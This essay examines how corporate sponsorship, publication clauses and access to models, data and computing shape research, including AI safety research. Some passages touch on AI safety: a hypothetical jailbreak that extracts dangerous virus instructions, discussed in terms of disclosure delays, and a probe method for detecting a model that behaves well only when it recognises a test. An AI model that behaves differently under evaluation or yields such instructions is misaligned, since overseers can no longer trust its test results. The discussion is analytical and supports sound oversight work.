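*The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (2017) reports that trials with for-profit funding had higher odds of a favourable outcome, mainly because of drug trials that used surrogate endpoints, the stand-in measures that misled heart doctors about anti-arrhythmic drugs. Technology companies can make similar choices. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study in which Twitter tested whether fact-checking notes reduced the spread of misleading posts. The study measured sharing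 only after a note appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. Suppose people would share a post 1,000 times without a note, 800 of them before the note would appear. If the note halves the remaining 200 shares, the study can report a 50% reduction, though total sharing has fallen by 10%.

Experiments in which people give up social media for a few weeks can miss harm that develops slowly, and the participants are still surrounded by people who use it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to studying a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. Short trials are much cheaper and easier to run than long ones, so researchers have reasons unrelated to the sponsor to prefer them.

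A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta used a looser threshold of 0.1 in research on how its platform benefited people's well-being, and the usual 0.05 in research on whether it increased voter turnout. But when Meta worked with outside academics on possible harms around the 2020 US election, the researchers applied a stricter test by adjusting their results for the number of comparisons they had made.

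One of those results was a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. Its p-value was 0.015, which would normally count as significant, but the adjustment raised it to 0.076, so the researchers reported no significant effect. The adjusted result would still have been significant under the threshold of 0.1 that Meta had used for well-being.

The stricter test was good practice. If researchers run 20 independent tests where there is no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05, and an 88% chance that at least one will fall below 0.1. But a company that uses strict tests for harms and loose ones for benefits will publish a flattering record, even if every figure in it is correct. Bak-Coleman and colleagues base the contrast on a few papers by different teams, so it doesn't show that anyone at Meta set the thresholds with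 this in mind.

AI safety researchers have at least as much freedom in how they design their tests. Suppose a harmful request gets past a chatbot's safeguards 2% of the time. A researcher who tries each request once will report a failure rate of 2%. One who tries each request 100 times, as a determined attacker might, will get through at least once for 87% of requests if the attempts are independent. Both could publish honest papers, but the chatbot's developer would much prefer the 2% figure.

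### Cause, or choice of partner

Cochrane concludes that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results. But sponsored and independent studies could also differ because companies fund people who already agree with them, or because companies test their most promising products. Almond, Du and Papp offer no causal evidence, as Bordoff and Heal stress. The three gas-friendly centres with gas company money could be the result of industrial selection, in which companies fund researchers who already favour gas without changing anyone's mind.

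The distinction matters more to a university deciding whether to accept the money, because it needs to know whether the money would change its findings. It matters less to a legislator reading a centre's report on gas, who needs to know that the report may favour the sponsor, whatever the reason.

Different companies often fund trials that compare the same psychiatric drugs, and Oostrom (2024) used this in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* to test whether sponsorship affects results. If drug A does better against drug B when A's maker pays than when someone else does, A's own merits can't explain the difference. Oostrom compared trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and found that a drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer was the sponsor. She told Health Tech World, in *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*, that removing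 this effect would cut the gap between a sponsored drug and the others in its trial by about half.

The trials' observable characteristics did not explain the difference, but publication bias was an important factor. Many of the trials may therefore have been honest, and the difference may have come from which ones were published. The comparison also can't rule out that companies chose investigators whose methods suited their drugs.

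Successive drafts of a paper can provide more direct evidence. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares two drafts of a tobacco-funded article with the published version. Philip Morris executives sent formal comments on the first draft, and the conclusions about second-hand smoke changed before publication. This shows a sponsor influencing a finding, but the company had sought out consultants to write on the subject, and a university centre's relationship with a donor is usually much looser. Researchers at a centre may be more prone to reciprocity bias, a feeling that they ought to return a favour, which Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* discusses in connection with oil companies.

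The most useful evidence about centres would come from comparing their reports before and after a sponsor arrived. Suppose readers who don't know where the reports came from rate 60% of a centre's gas reports as favourable before it gets gas money and 75% afterwards. Over the same years, the figure at similar centres without such money rises from 50% to 55%. The sponsored centre's figure was already 10 points higher before the funding, which suggests the company chose a centre that was already friendlier to gas. It then rose 15 points while the figure elsewhere rose 5, so the funding may account for the extra 10. If both figures had risen 5 points, the company's choice of centre alone could explain the gap.

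Tracking the same authors before and after a sponsor arrives could help explain a shift in a centre's findings. If the centre's average became friendlier but individual authors' findings did not, the funding probably affected who was hired or let the friendlier authors write more. The same authors can also be tracked after a sponsor leaves, though a centre that hopes to win the sponsor back may not change its tone at once.

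The Columbia reports in the gas study could not be used for such a test because they begin in 2014, and the university has been reviewing large fossil fuel gifts to the centre since that year, so there is no obvious period without the money. The centre also pools most of these gifts with its other unrestricted income, so no one can match a gift to a report. Across the Columbia, MIT and Stanford centres, only 23% of reports explicitly acknowledged their funding.

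### A test for AI safety findings

It isn't clear whether anyone has compared what company-funded and independently funded researchers conclude about the safety of the same AI models. The studies by Abdalla and Abdalla, Strauss and colleagues, and Gnewuch and Ruas did not record whether findings favoured the funder. Results from other industries vary too much to provide a usable estimate. Industry-linked work was about 7 times as likely as independent work to reach favourable conclusions in reviews of passive smoking, but only 1.3 times as likely in studies of drugs.

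Oostrom's method would suit AI well, because researchers often run several companies' models through the same safety tests. An investigator could collect papers that compare the same two models and check whether each model looks safer when its developer has supported the work. The papers would have to test the same versions, since developers update their models often. The investigator would also need to count free computing credits and early access as support.

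If 50% of independent papers favoured a given model and 67% of papers supported by its developer did, the difference would be the size Cochrane found. The investigator would need about 130 papers in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Fewer than ten in each would probably be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the passive smoking reviews. Strauss and colleagues found more than a thousand safety papers, so finding enough papers may be easier than finding out who paid for them.

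## Who decides what is published

In Oostrom's comparison of psychiatric drug trials, drugs looked more effective in trials their makers funded, partly because of which trials were published. A university centre can guard against this by writing the right to publish into its contract with the sponsor. Sponsors have negotiated terms ranging from a few weeks' notice of a paper to a veto over its publication.

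### Publication clauses from weakest to strongest

| Clause | What the sponsor can do | Likely fate of an unwelcome finding |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Read the paper before the public does | It appears on time, and the sponsor has a reply ready |
| Review period | Have its confidential information removed, or file a patent application first | It appears a month or two late |
| Right to comment | Suggest changes that the authors may reject | It appears, perhaps in softer words |
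| Right to delay | Hold the paper back for a set time | It may appear after the product launch or vote it could have affected |
| Right to approve | Refuse permission | It may never appear |

Contracts often combine several of these. Review periods are usually there to protect patents. In Europe, an inventor who publishes before filing a patent application generally loses the right to a patent, so a company with an option on the centre's inventions needs time to read a paper and file.

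The US National Institutes of Health has advised the universities it funds that delaying publication by 30 to 60 days is reasonable. Stanford's policy on openness in research accepts a short delay for patenting or for a sponsor's comments, normally up to about 90 days. This applies only if there is no reason at the outset to expect that the sponsor will try to suppress the work or change its substance.

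A sponsor's right to remove confidential information from a paper can be much stronger than it looks, depending on who defines "confidential". If the term covers only source code and customer records, the authors lose little. If it covers anything they learned from the sponsor's system, the sponsor could remove the system's failure rate and would have something close to a veto. More than a third of the university-industry centres that Richard Florida and his Carnegie Mellon colleagues surveyed around 1990 let companies have information deleted from papers, and more than half let them delay publication.

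### What a 60-day review does to a deadline

Even a short review can delay an AI paper by months, because researchers publish much of their work at conferences with fixed deadlines. Suppose a conference takes submissions until 15 May, and a contract gives the sponsor 60 days to review each paper before submission. The authors must send the sponsor a finished draft by 16 March. If they finish on 1 May, the review ends on 30 June and they miss the conference. If the next suitable deadline is 25 September, the review has delayed submission by 133 days.

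Better wording would avoid most of this. If the 60 days must pass before publication rather than before submission, the sponsor can read the paper during the conference's review, which usually takes months. Many AI researchers post their papers online as soon as they submit them, and they would still have to wait to do that. The contract should also specify whether a new experiment added at a reviewer's request starts another 60 days.

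### Novartis and a Berkeley department

In 1998 the University of California, Berkeley made an agreement covering a whole department with Novartis, a Swiss drug and agricultural biotechnology company. Berkeley had launched an auction that April to find a company for a broad alliance in plant genetics, and Novartis was the finalist, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Novartis*.

Novartis promised the Department of Plant and Microbial Biology $25 million over five years. The department distributed the $5 million a year among its faculty through an internal competition (Rudy and Ten Eyck 2006, *Institutional and/versus commercial media coverage*). In return for the money, Novartis got first claim on a share of the department's patents equal to its share of the department's research funding. The claim extended to work that other funders had paid for, unless those funders excluded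 it. California Healthline's *NOVARTIS* put the share at 30% to 40% of discoveries, which implies total research funding of roughly $12 million to $17 million a year.

Under its agreement with Berkeley, Novartis could review papers before publication and delay them by up to about four months, longer than the 90 days Stanford normally accepts. It also held two of the five seats on the committee that allocated the money. About three years into the agreement, Kreeger reported in *University Bargains with Students' Rights* that the review covered work by graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, whom Berkeley had not consulted. The faculty negotiators had signed confidentiality agreements, which would have made it difficult to consult these researchers. A sociologist's report commissioned by Berkeley described lasting anger and confusion. However, many students said Novartis had not interfered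 with their publications or slowed their work.

The department belonged to the College of Natural Resources, which was already divided between molecular biologists and researchers who favoured ecological farming. The college's dean had negotiated for it to keep an unusually large share of the overhead payments. Rudy and Ten Eyck, who were both on the team that later evaluated the agreement, found that some people in the college's other departments felt the deal would taint them too, although they had played no part in the talks. Supporters thought the critics were really objecting to genetically modified crops, but the critics were mostly worried about industry's growing influence over public science.

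Lawrence Busch, a sociologist at Michigan State University, led the two-year outside evaluation, which appeared in 2004, after the agreement had ended. The reviewers generally regarded the deal as normal for universities "adjusting to the emerging norms of university-based economic development", according to AANS Neurosurgeon's *Information Influence Innovation*. However, they advised Berkeley to avoid industry agreements that cover whole academic units, and concluded that the Novartis deal had played a role in Berkeley denying tenure to Ignacio Chapela, a biologist in the college who had opposed the deal. Berkeley granted him tenure in 2005.

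The agreement is therefore weak evidence that a right to delay leads a company to suppress research. Novartis was paying for basic plant genetics, a field in which few results could have embarrassed it. A sponsor would have much more reason to use the same clause at a centre that tests whether its product is dangerous. Busch said in a radio interview that the subtle influences of industry funding are difficult to determine.

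### Philip Morris and Virginia Commonwealth University

Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), a public university in Richmond, gave a sponsor the strongest right in the table. In 2006 it signed a contract to do research for Philip Morris USA, the country's largest tobacco company. Hardly anyone on campus knew about the contract until May 2008, when The New York Times' *At One University, Tobacco Money Is a Secret* revealed its terms. Professors could not publish or discuss their results without the company's permission. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *University Signed Secretive Grant Contract From Tobacco Company* (2008) noted that Philip Morris alone could decide whether results were published.

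The contract also barred university officials from commenting on the project, according to UPI (2008). A professor elsewhere had no way to learn that VCU had studied a question, and so could not ask what it had found.

VCU already had a rule against this. The Las Vegas Sun's *Joe Camel meets academia* (2008) quotes it: "University faculty and students must be free to publish their results." Francis Macrina, VCU's vice-president for research, acknowledged that many of the contract's provisions violated the guidelines. He told The New York Times that the university had believed it could accept the wording.

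The university's president, Eugene Trani, defended the arrangement at first. In *An open letter to the VCU Community* (Trani, 2008), he called it a "research services contract" and assured staff that VCU's company-sponsored research met the highest standards. Companies do pay university laboratories for routine services, such as analysing samples, and secrecy is easier to justify for that work because neither side expects it to lead to a paper. But the defence doesn't fit well with Macrina's admission that the contract broke the university's rules for sponsored research.

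The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Philip Morris Funds University Research* points out that when VCU made the contract, Trani sat on the board of Universal Corporation, which sold tobacco leaf to Philip Morris. This gave him a conflict of interest, though it isn't evidence that he influenced the terms. Macrina later headed a task force on company-sponsored research and told a campus meeting that the university had made a mistake and would not sign another agreement that supported secrecy.

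Philip Morris accepted very different terms at the University of Virginia, which used a 2007 gift from the company to set up a research programme on diseases associated with smoking. The programme awarded $10 million over three years to nine researchers, and the University of Virginia (2008) said they could publish without any contact with the company. Internal and external reviewers ranked the applications, and an outside board of doctors and scientists oversaw the process. This money was a gift, whereas the VCU agreement bought services. Still, the company agreed to opposite publication terms at the two universities within about a year, so VCU might have been able to get better terms if it had insisted.

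Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed administrators at 107 American medical schools about the contracts they would accept for clinical trials. In the results, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005, more than 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise a paper or decide whether findings should be published. Approval rights like those VCU granted seem to be rare, at least among universities that have thought about the question in advance.

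### How often researchers delay or withhold results

Surveys of researchers give a better idea of ordinary practice than two disputed contracts. David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed life scientists at American universities for a 1997 article in *JAMA*, and 2,167 replied. About 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included patents, protecting their lead over competitors and slowing the spread of undesired results.

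Scientists with research ties to industry were more likely to report such delays (odds ratio 1.34), and those commercialising their own research were more likely still (odds ratio 3.15). If 18% of scientists with neither connection had delayed a paper, the figure would be about 23% for those with industry ties and 41% for those commercialising their own research. A professor's own start-up may therefore be more likely to delay a paper than a sponsor is.

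Dirk Czarnitzki, Christoph Grimpe and Andrew Toole studied industry sponsorship in *Delay and Secrecy* (2015), using survey data on German academics in a range of fields. After adjusting for possible differences between researchers who seek outside money and those who don't, they found that industry sponsorship was associated with more delay and secrecy, and concluded that it jeopardises the disclosure of academic research. In a related study of 837 German scientists, Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Maikel Pellens found that those with industry funding were twice as likely to refuse other researchers' requests for materials, data or other research inputs.

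These surveys rely on researchers to report their own secrecy, which some will understate. They also record delays without showing whether the sponsor demanded them, the contract allowed them or the researcher preferred them. The researchers surveyed work in fields where patents matter a great deal. AI safety researchers patent less of their work, so patenting, the most common reason for delay in biology, may hardly apply to them. Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey of AI safety researchers.

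### Papers that no clause protects

A publication clause does nothing for studies that researchers never propose because they expect the sponsor to dislike them.

Other studies end without a paper. When researchers look for an effect and don't find one, the null result is harder to publish and less exciting to write about. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 social science experiments accepted by the same publicly funded survey programme. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), they reported that researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones. No company had an interest in the outcome, so sponsors can't be the main reason null results go unwritten.

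Leaving null results unpublished can help or hurt the sponsor. If a chatbot company pays for a study of whether its product makes teenagers lonelier, a null result is good news, and the company loses out if the result goes unpublished. If it pays for a test of a new safeguard, a null result means the safeguard didn't work. A company that helps researchers write up the first kind of result and shows no interest in the second will end up with a flattering set of publications without blocking any.

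A university can also close a project, regardless of what its contracts allow staff to publish. Joan Donovan, who had led a research project on online disinformation at Harvard Kennedy School, alleged in December 2023 that the school began to restrict her work after a donor with ties to Facebook objected to it, and later shut the project down. She had obtained a large set of internal Facebook documents leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen, and planned to make them available to researchers. She connected the school's actions with a $500 million pledge to Harvard in 2021 from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan. The money was for an institute that studies natural and artificial intelligence.

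Harvard denied that donors had interfered. It said the Kennedy School requires a faculty member to lead each research project, that Donovan was on the staff but not the faculty, and that the school had tried and failed to find a professor to take over. It also said that it did not fire her, that most of her team stayed on in other roles, and that the school later published an archive of the Facebook documents. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative said it had no part in her departure.

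The size and timing of the pledge show that Harvard had a motive to please Zuckerberg, but not that it acted on that motive. Dated records of how the school applied its rule on faculty leadership could help to settle the dispute. Harvard's explanation would look much stronger if the school had enforced the rule against other projects before the donor complained, and Donovan's would look much stronger if it had let staff members keep leading similar projects.

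### What OpenAI's published terms promise

On 12 November 2026 OpenAI announced $2 million for research on AI and children, with unusually clear terms on publication. The money goes to a scientific network under an international coalition for children's rights and protection, and pays for research tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits for children. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and their findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive.

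These terms rule out a company's right to approve papers. They also go beyond allowing publication by requiring that inconclusive findings be published, including the null results that usually go unwritten. OpenAI's summary sets no deadline, though, and leaves open whether the company sees papers in advance. The terms come from a charter that OpenAI signed at the Paris Peace Forum that week. Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) includes a joint commitment to independent research, with annexes on organising the research programme and communicating its results. A company would find it harder to back out of a promise in a public charter than one in a private contract with a single university.

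Two months earlier OpenAI had offered $5 million of its own grants, on weaker terms, for research on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) strongly encourages researchers to make their findings public but does not require it. Every team must send OpenAI a final report, and an interim update in early 2027 that includes early findings where appropriate. A team can publish unwelcome findings, but if it loses interest or decides that publishing isn't worth a quarrel with its funder, OpenAI will still receive the findings while the public will not.

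OpenAI also has more say over which studies are done, because its own experts and advisers select the projects it funds. The criteria include how well a project complements OpenAI's internal research agenda and how far people could trust its findings, whether they turned out well or badly for AI companies. Successful applicants may have to sign a further agreement, which could add publication terms.

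Competition for such grants gives applicants a reason to be careful about what they propose. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 applications. Grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, so the programme could pay for only 20 projects of the largest size. With so much competition, an applicant with two good ideas will probably submit the one that the company seems more likely to welcome.

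Small grants can also make the right to publish less useful. In an article published by UC Riverside (2025), scientists who study child development and AI called the mental health grants "measly" and compared them with the US National Institute of Mental Health's median research project grant in 2024, which was $642,918. They argued that good research on mental health harms needs large samples, access to patients and support for people at risk. A team that can afford to follow only 50 teenagers is likely to miss a modest harm, even if it is free to publish what it finds. This objection applies less to the later teen grants, which go up to $1 million each.

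### Findings that could help attackers

AI safety researchers sometimes have a good reason, unrelated to patents, to withhold results. Suppose a university team finds a prompt that, in 40% of attempts, makes a chatbot give instructions for producing a dangerous virus. If the team publishes the prompt immediately, anyone can use it until the company fixes the fault. Software security researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades by telling the manufacturer first and publishing after a fixed period. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for a fix.

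A sponsor could use this argument to protect its reputation, because a finding that helps attackers often embarrasses the company too. A company worried about attacks would usually ask the team to leave out the wording of the attack, which an attacker needs, but could let the team report that the safeguard fails 40% of the time, which models are affected and whether the company has fixed them. Customers and regulators need that information, but a company worried about its image would want to withhold the failure rate.

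The length of a delay can also help show whether security is the real reason for it. A security delay should end once the company has fixed the fault or had a fair chance to, and a delay with no end date gives the company no reason to hurry. Security is probably not the company's main concern if it holds back a paper describing an attack that worked but promotes one describing, in equal detail, an attack that narrowly failed, since attackers could learn from both.

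Fixing the sponsor's product may not make publication safe, because the same attack wording may work on several companies' chatbots, including models that anyone can download and that no company can repair after release. Occasionally, attackers can work out where to look just from learning that an attack is possible. A contract can allow for these risks without giving the sponsor a veto, for instance by limiting the delay to operational details and letting an outside security specialist settle disagreements. The sponsor's control of data and models can also give it power over a study well before there is a paper, and a publication clause doesn't limit that power.

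Much AI safety research would be of no use to an attacker. For example, a sponsor would struggle to justify delaying, on security grounds, a finding that some teenagers become dependent on a chatbot. A delay might be easier to justify for a study of the same chatbot's safeguards against encouraging self-harm, if the study listed the prompts that got past them.

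## Models, data and computing power as a form of sponsorship

A right to publish is little help to researchers who can't get the evidence. Unlike a car, which a safety researcher can buy and crash, a chatbot usually stays on the company's own servers. Researchers can pay to use it, but the company can change it overnight and holds the only full record of what millions of people have typed into it. For some safety research, access to the model and that record is therefore more useful than a grant.

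### Five kinds of access

Researchers with ordinary paid access send requests to a model and read its answers, as any customer does. This is enough to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, and it is often cheap. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If a team tries 1,000 harmful requests 100 times each, and each attempt takes 1,000 tokens, the test uses 100 million tokens, which would cost $1,000 at a hypothetical price of $10 per million. Testing AI agents that work for hours on a single task costs far more.

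Free credits cover the cost of using a company's models but do not change what researchers can see. The company's terms of use still apply and commonly forbid attempts to get harmful output, so a team testing safeguards may need the company's permission more than its credits.

Access to a model's inner workings means access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training, or to its activations, the values it computes while handling a request. Suppose a model behaves well in every safety test. From its answers alone, researchers can't easily tell whether it is safe or has recognised the tests. With its activations, they could:

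1. Record them for 1,000 requests that are obviously tests and 1,000 that are not.
2. Train a simple program to tell the two sets apart.
3. Check whether the "test" pattern also appears during safety tests that are meant to look realistic.
4. Suppress the pattern and see whether the model starts to misbehave.

A company can allow this without handing over the weights by running the researchers' code on its own machines, but it then sees what they are looking for.

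User data is a record of what people did with a product and how it responded. Donated computing is time on powerful chips, which researchers can use to run, retrain or deliberately damage models they already have.

| Kind of access | A question it makes possible | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | How often does the model give dangerous instructions? | Why it does so, and how often real users ask |
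| Free credits | Does it still fail after many more attempts, or on longer tasks? | The same things |
| Inner workings | Does it behave well only when it recognises a test? | What people do with it |
| User data | Do some teenagers use it more and more over a year? | Whether a different design would have prevented this, unless the company runs an experiment |
| Donated computing | Can a little retraining remove a model's safeguards? | Anything about a model the researchers can't download |

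Credits and computing would do little to fill the gap in research on systems in use, much of which would need user data.

### What companies are providing in 2026

On 13 October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA announced a "compute donation valued at $250 million over five years" for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that researchers would get the computing through NVIDIA's British cloud partners, on machines in Britain. The company had not yet settled the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms.

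Most of the computing power is for the wider British AI safety community. The rest will go to Imperial College London and two laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London (UCL). Imperial did not say which projects or departments would benefit, according to an article in its student newspaper, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026).

NVIDIA has narrowed the agenda to agent security, the security of open models and ways to counter threats. The work will use NVIDIA's OpenShell software and its Sentry reference design. As Dina points out, NVIDIA is also paying for computing that its partners sell and that runs on its chips. If the research makes companies more willing to use AI agents, NVIDIA will probably sell more chips. That doesn't make the research less useful, since insecure agents are a real danger. But a study of whether governments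 should limit AI developers' computing power would fit the programme, and NVIDIA's interests, much less well.

Eleven days later the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from two frontier labs. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) sets out the companies' shares:

- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and "trusted access" to its most capable relevant models
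- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and dedicated technical support

Trusted access generally means that a company gives approved users models or functions it withholds from the public. This matters in biology, where a public chatbot may refuse a vaccine researcher's question because a terrorist could ask the same one.

The laboratory will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, not a university centre, though it plans to work with universities. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Both tasks use the companies' models as tools, but do not require the laboratory to find out whether those models could help someone make a weapon, which would be a much more awkward subject for the companies. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with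 OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the government had not named a director, a site or a start date, or said how long the £100 million would last.

Anthropic's arrangement with the Australian National University is smaller and has little to do with AI safety. ANU reports a donation of A$500,000, which will give computing students access to Anthropic's Claude models regardless of their finances. A medical team is using Claude to analyse genetic data from people with rare diseases. Anthropic's cooperation on safety research comes under a separate memorandum with the Australian government, which includes a commitment to work with the country's AI Safety Institute. The university's credits should therefore not be counted as sponsorship of safety research. They could still affect the university, because a large first-year course and several others will teach students to build software with one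 company's product.

### Why a credit is not cash

A company normally values its credits at the list price a customer would pay. This can differ greatly from what the credits cost the company and from what they are worth to the centre.

Suppose the hypothetical centre spends $100,000 of its $2 million annual budget on using AI models. A company gives it $1 million in credits and will announce the gift at that value in a press release. The credits save the centre the $100,000 and let it run extra experiments for which the director would have been willing to pay $200,000. The director would be equally happy with $300,000 in cash, so the credits are worth that much to the centre. If each dollar of credit costs the company 40 cents in chips and electricity, the gift costs it at most $400,000, and less if some credits expire unused.

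The choice of valuation changes how dependent the centre looks. At list price, the company supplies a third of the centre's resources, and the other funders would have to give 50% more to replace its contribution. At the director's valuation, the company supplies 13%, and the other funders would have to give 15% more.

The British biosecurity laboratory shows the same problem on a larger scale. At face value, the two companies provide two thirds of the £300 million. If their credits were worth 30% of list price to the laboratory, as in the invented example, they would provide £60 million out of £160 million, or 38%. The government's £100 million is the only cash announced so far, so for now it is the only money that can pay salaries. Public money can also pay university researchers. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reports that laboratories at the two universities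 received £60 million in British funding in June 2026. NVIDIA's donation has a face value roughly three times as large, but it can't be used to pay salaries.

The value of a multi-year promise of computing also depends on prices. If NVIDIA promised, for each of five years, the number of chip-hours that $50 million buys in the first year, and the price of a chip-hour fell by 30% a year, the computing would have a market price of $50 million, $35 million, $24.5 million, $17.2 million and $12 million, or about $139 million in all. If NVIDIA instead promised $50 million of computing at each year's prices, researchers would get more chip-hours every year. The contract needs to specify whether the promise is for a fixed number of chip-hours or a fixed dollar amount.

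List price can also be too low. An unreleased model has no list price, and researchers who need it can't buy it anywhere else. If the biosecurity laboratory builds a system for detecting outbreaks around one company's model, switching to another company's model might cost more than the credits were worth.

### Social Science One

The best-documented cases of research that depended on a company's permission come from Meta. In 2018 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to share data with academics through a new body called Social Science One. Facebook was under political pressure because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users without their consent.

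Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that researchers waited almost two years for the data, nearly half the length of a four-year doctorate. After publishing several papers, the researchers learned that the dataset left out nearly half of the users whose political leanings it should have covered. If 6% of the users in a dataset shared false stories but only 2% of an equally large missing group did, researchers would report 6% when the true figure was 4%, and collecting more data from the same source would not correct the error.

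Bak-Coleman and colleagues say there is no sign that Facebook caused these problems on purpose. The company cited privacy when it restricted the data, and it had good reason to be careful because it had just let a consultancy misuse personal information. But it also gave private companies less restricted data for free. The academics had no other data to check theirs against, so they had to trust the company whose effects they were studying.

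### The 2020 election studies

In 2020 Meta began a more ambitious project with academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's politics around that year's US election. This time the researchers could run experiments on the platforms themselves. In one experiment, some consenting users saw posts in chronological order for three months, while others kept the usual algorithmic feed. The change did not significantly affect how politically polarised they were.

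Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to the company. They could choose the rest of the academic team, but only from people who had taken part in Social Science One. Every experimental design also needed Meta's approval. A company with that power can reject experiments likely to find harm, and the public would see only the experiments it had approved. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe this as a risk but do not identify a design that Meta rejected.

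During the study period Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content on its platforms. A later analysis found that such content became less common while the measures were in force. The researchers' papers did not disclose the measures, so the journals' editors and reviewers couldn't take them into account. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to fitting factories with air filters only while someone is measuring their pollution.

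Suppose, for example, that misleading stories normally make up 10% of what people see in the usual feed and 7% in a feed in time order. An experiment would find that the algorithm increases people's exposure to misleading stories. If temporary changes to the algorithm cut the 10% to 5% and left the other feed alone, the same experiment would find that the algorithm reduces their exposure. Because the researchers assigned users to the feeds at random, both results would be correct for the weeks in which they collected the data, but the second would be a poor guide to the platform in normal times.

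Meta and the academics had a substantial defence. The academics took no pay from Meta, and their lead authors had the final say over what the papers said. They had also preregistered the studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, and the project pointed to this as assurance that they "didn't hide any of the results". They departed from those plans, but one paper listed about three dozen changes, and a change of plan can be justified. Meta also had an obvious reason to tighten its rules around a tense election, whether or not anyone was studying it. No outsider could have changed the feeds of thousands of people without the company's help.

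Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, published his assessment in *Science* in 2023. He considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not think the project was a model for future work between companies and universities, and he called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and how the platforms worked, so they might not have known what to ask for.

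Preregistration and control over the text protect a study's results once the study is under way, but not the choice of experiments. They also couldn't make Meta report platform changes that the academics didn't know about. A better agreement would have required Meta to keep a dated log of every change likely to affect the results and to give it to the researchers before they published.

Meta has since limited the data it shares in a programme with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. Four selected laboratories will get data on teenage users but can't request data on which posts those teenagers saw. Meta's own research found that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image issues saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The laboratories could find out whether heavy users are unhappier, but not whether that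 kind of content is the reason. Withholding the posts protects teenagers' privacy, but Meta could have sorted the posts into categories and shared only the totals.

### Does access create dependence?

The argument that access makes researchers dependent on a company has four premises:

1. Researchers can answer some safety questions only with something the company owns.
2. The company decides who gets it, and can refuse or stop providing it.
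3. Researchers who lose it can't find a good enough substitute.
4. Researchers foresee this, and avoid questions or conclusions that might upset the company.

If all four are true, the company influences the research without having to ask for anything.

The Meta cases and the later history of social media research support the first two. Most platforms gave researchers extensive data in the mid-2010s, and most now provide little or none. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. That is $504,000 a year, the cost of two and a half researchers at the hypothetical centre.

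The fourth premise has the least evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that researchers who use both official data and data they collect themselves may hesitate to publish work based on their own data, for fear of losing access to the official data. This is plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens. Some researchers may also care more about a striking finding than about keeping their access.

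Open-weight models weaken the first and third premises. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download the model, examine its activations and retrain it. A developer can't take back a copy that a university has already downloaded, and another team can repeat the work years later on the same model. Open-weight models may be nearly as good as access to a closed model for studying how language models work in general, such as whether retraining removes safeguards. They are much less useful for finding out whether a particular closed model is safe, because that model may have been trained differently. The download also doesn't include any record of how people use the model.

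A large open-weight model needs a lot of computing power, which public money can provide. For example, Britain's public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, according to NVIDIA's *The AI Makers*. The machine runs on NVIDIA chips, so public funding did not remove the dependence on NVIDIA altogether. But a university that uses a public machine is in a much stronger position than one that relies on donated computing time, because the supplier has already sold the chips and can't withdraw them over an unwelcome paper. The supplier could still charge more for the next machine or stop supporting the software.

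NVIDIA's donation could make safety researchers less dependent on frontier labs if they used it to study open-weight models. They would then depend more on NVIDIA, but NVIDIA has less to lose than a chatbot's developer if the chatbot proves unsafe.

Neither open-weight models nor public computers provide user data. Researchers need the company's consent or a legal right to get it, and a legal right would remove the second premise. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, but it gives them no general right to examine the weights of a closed AI model. Bak-Coleman and colleagues welcome the law but warn that researchers may again face delays and poor data, since a company gains little by answering such requests quickly and well. To discover that users were missing from Social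 Science One's data, someone outside the company would have needed the power to compare the file with the company's own records, not just a right to receive it.

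## What happens when the sponsor leaves

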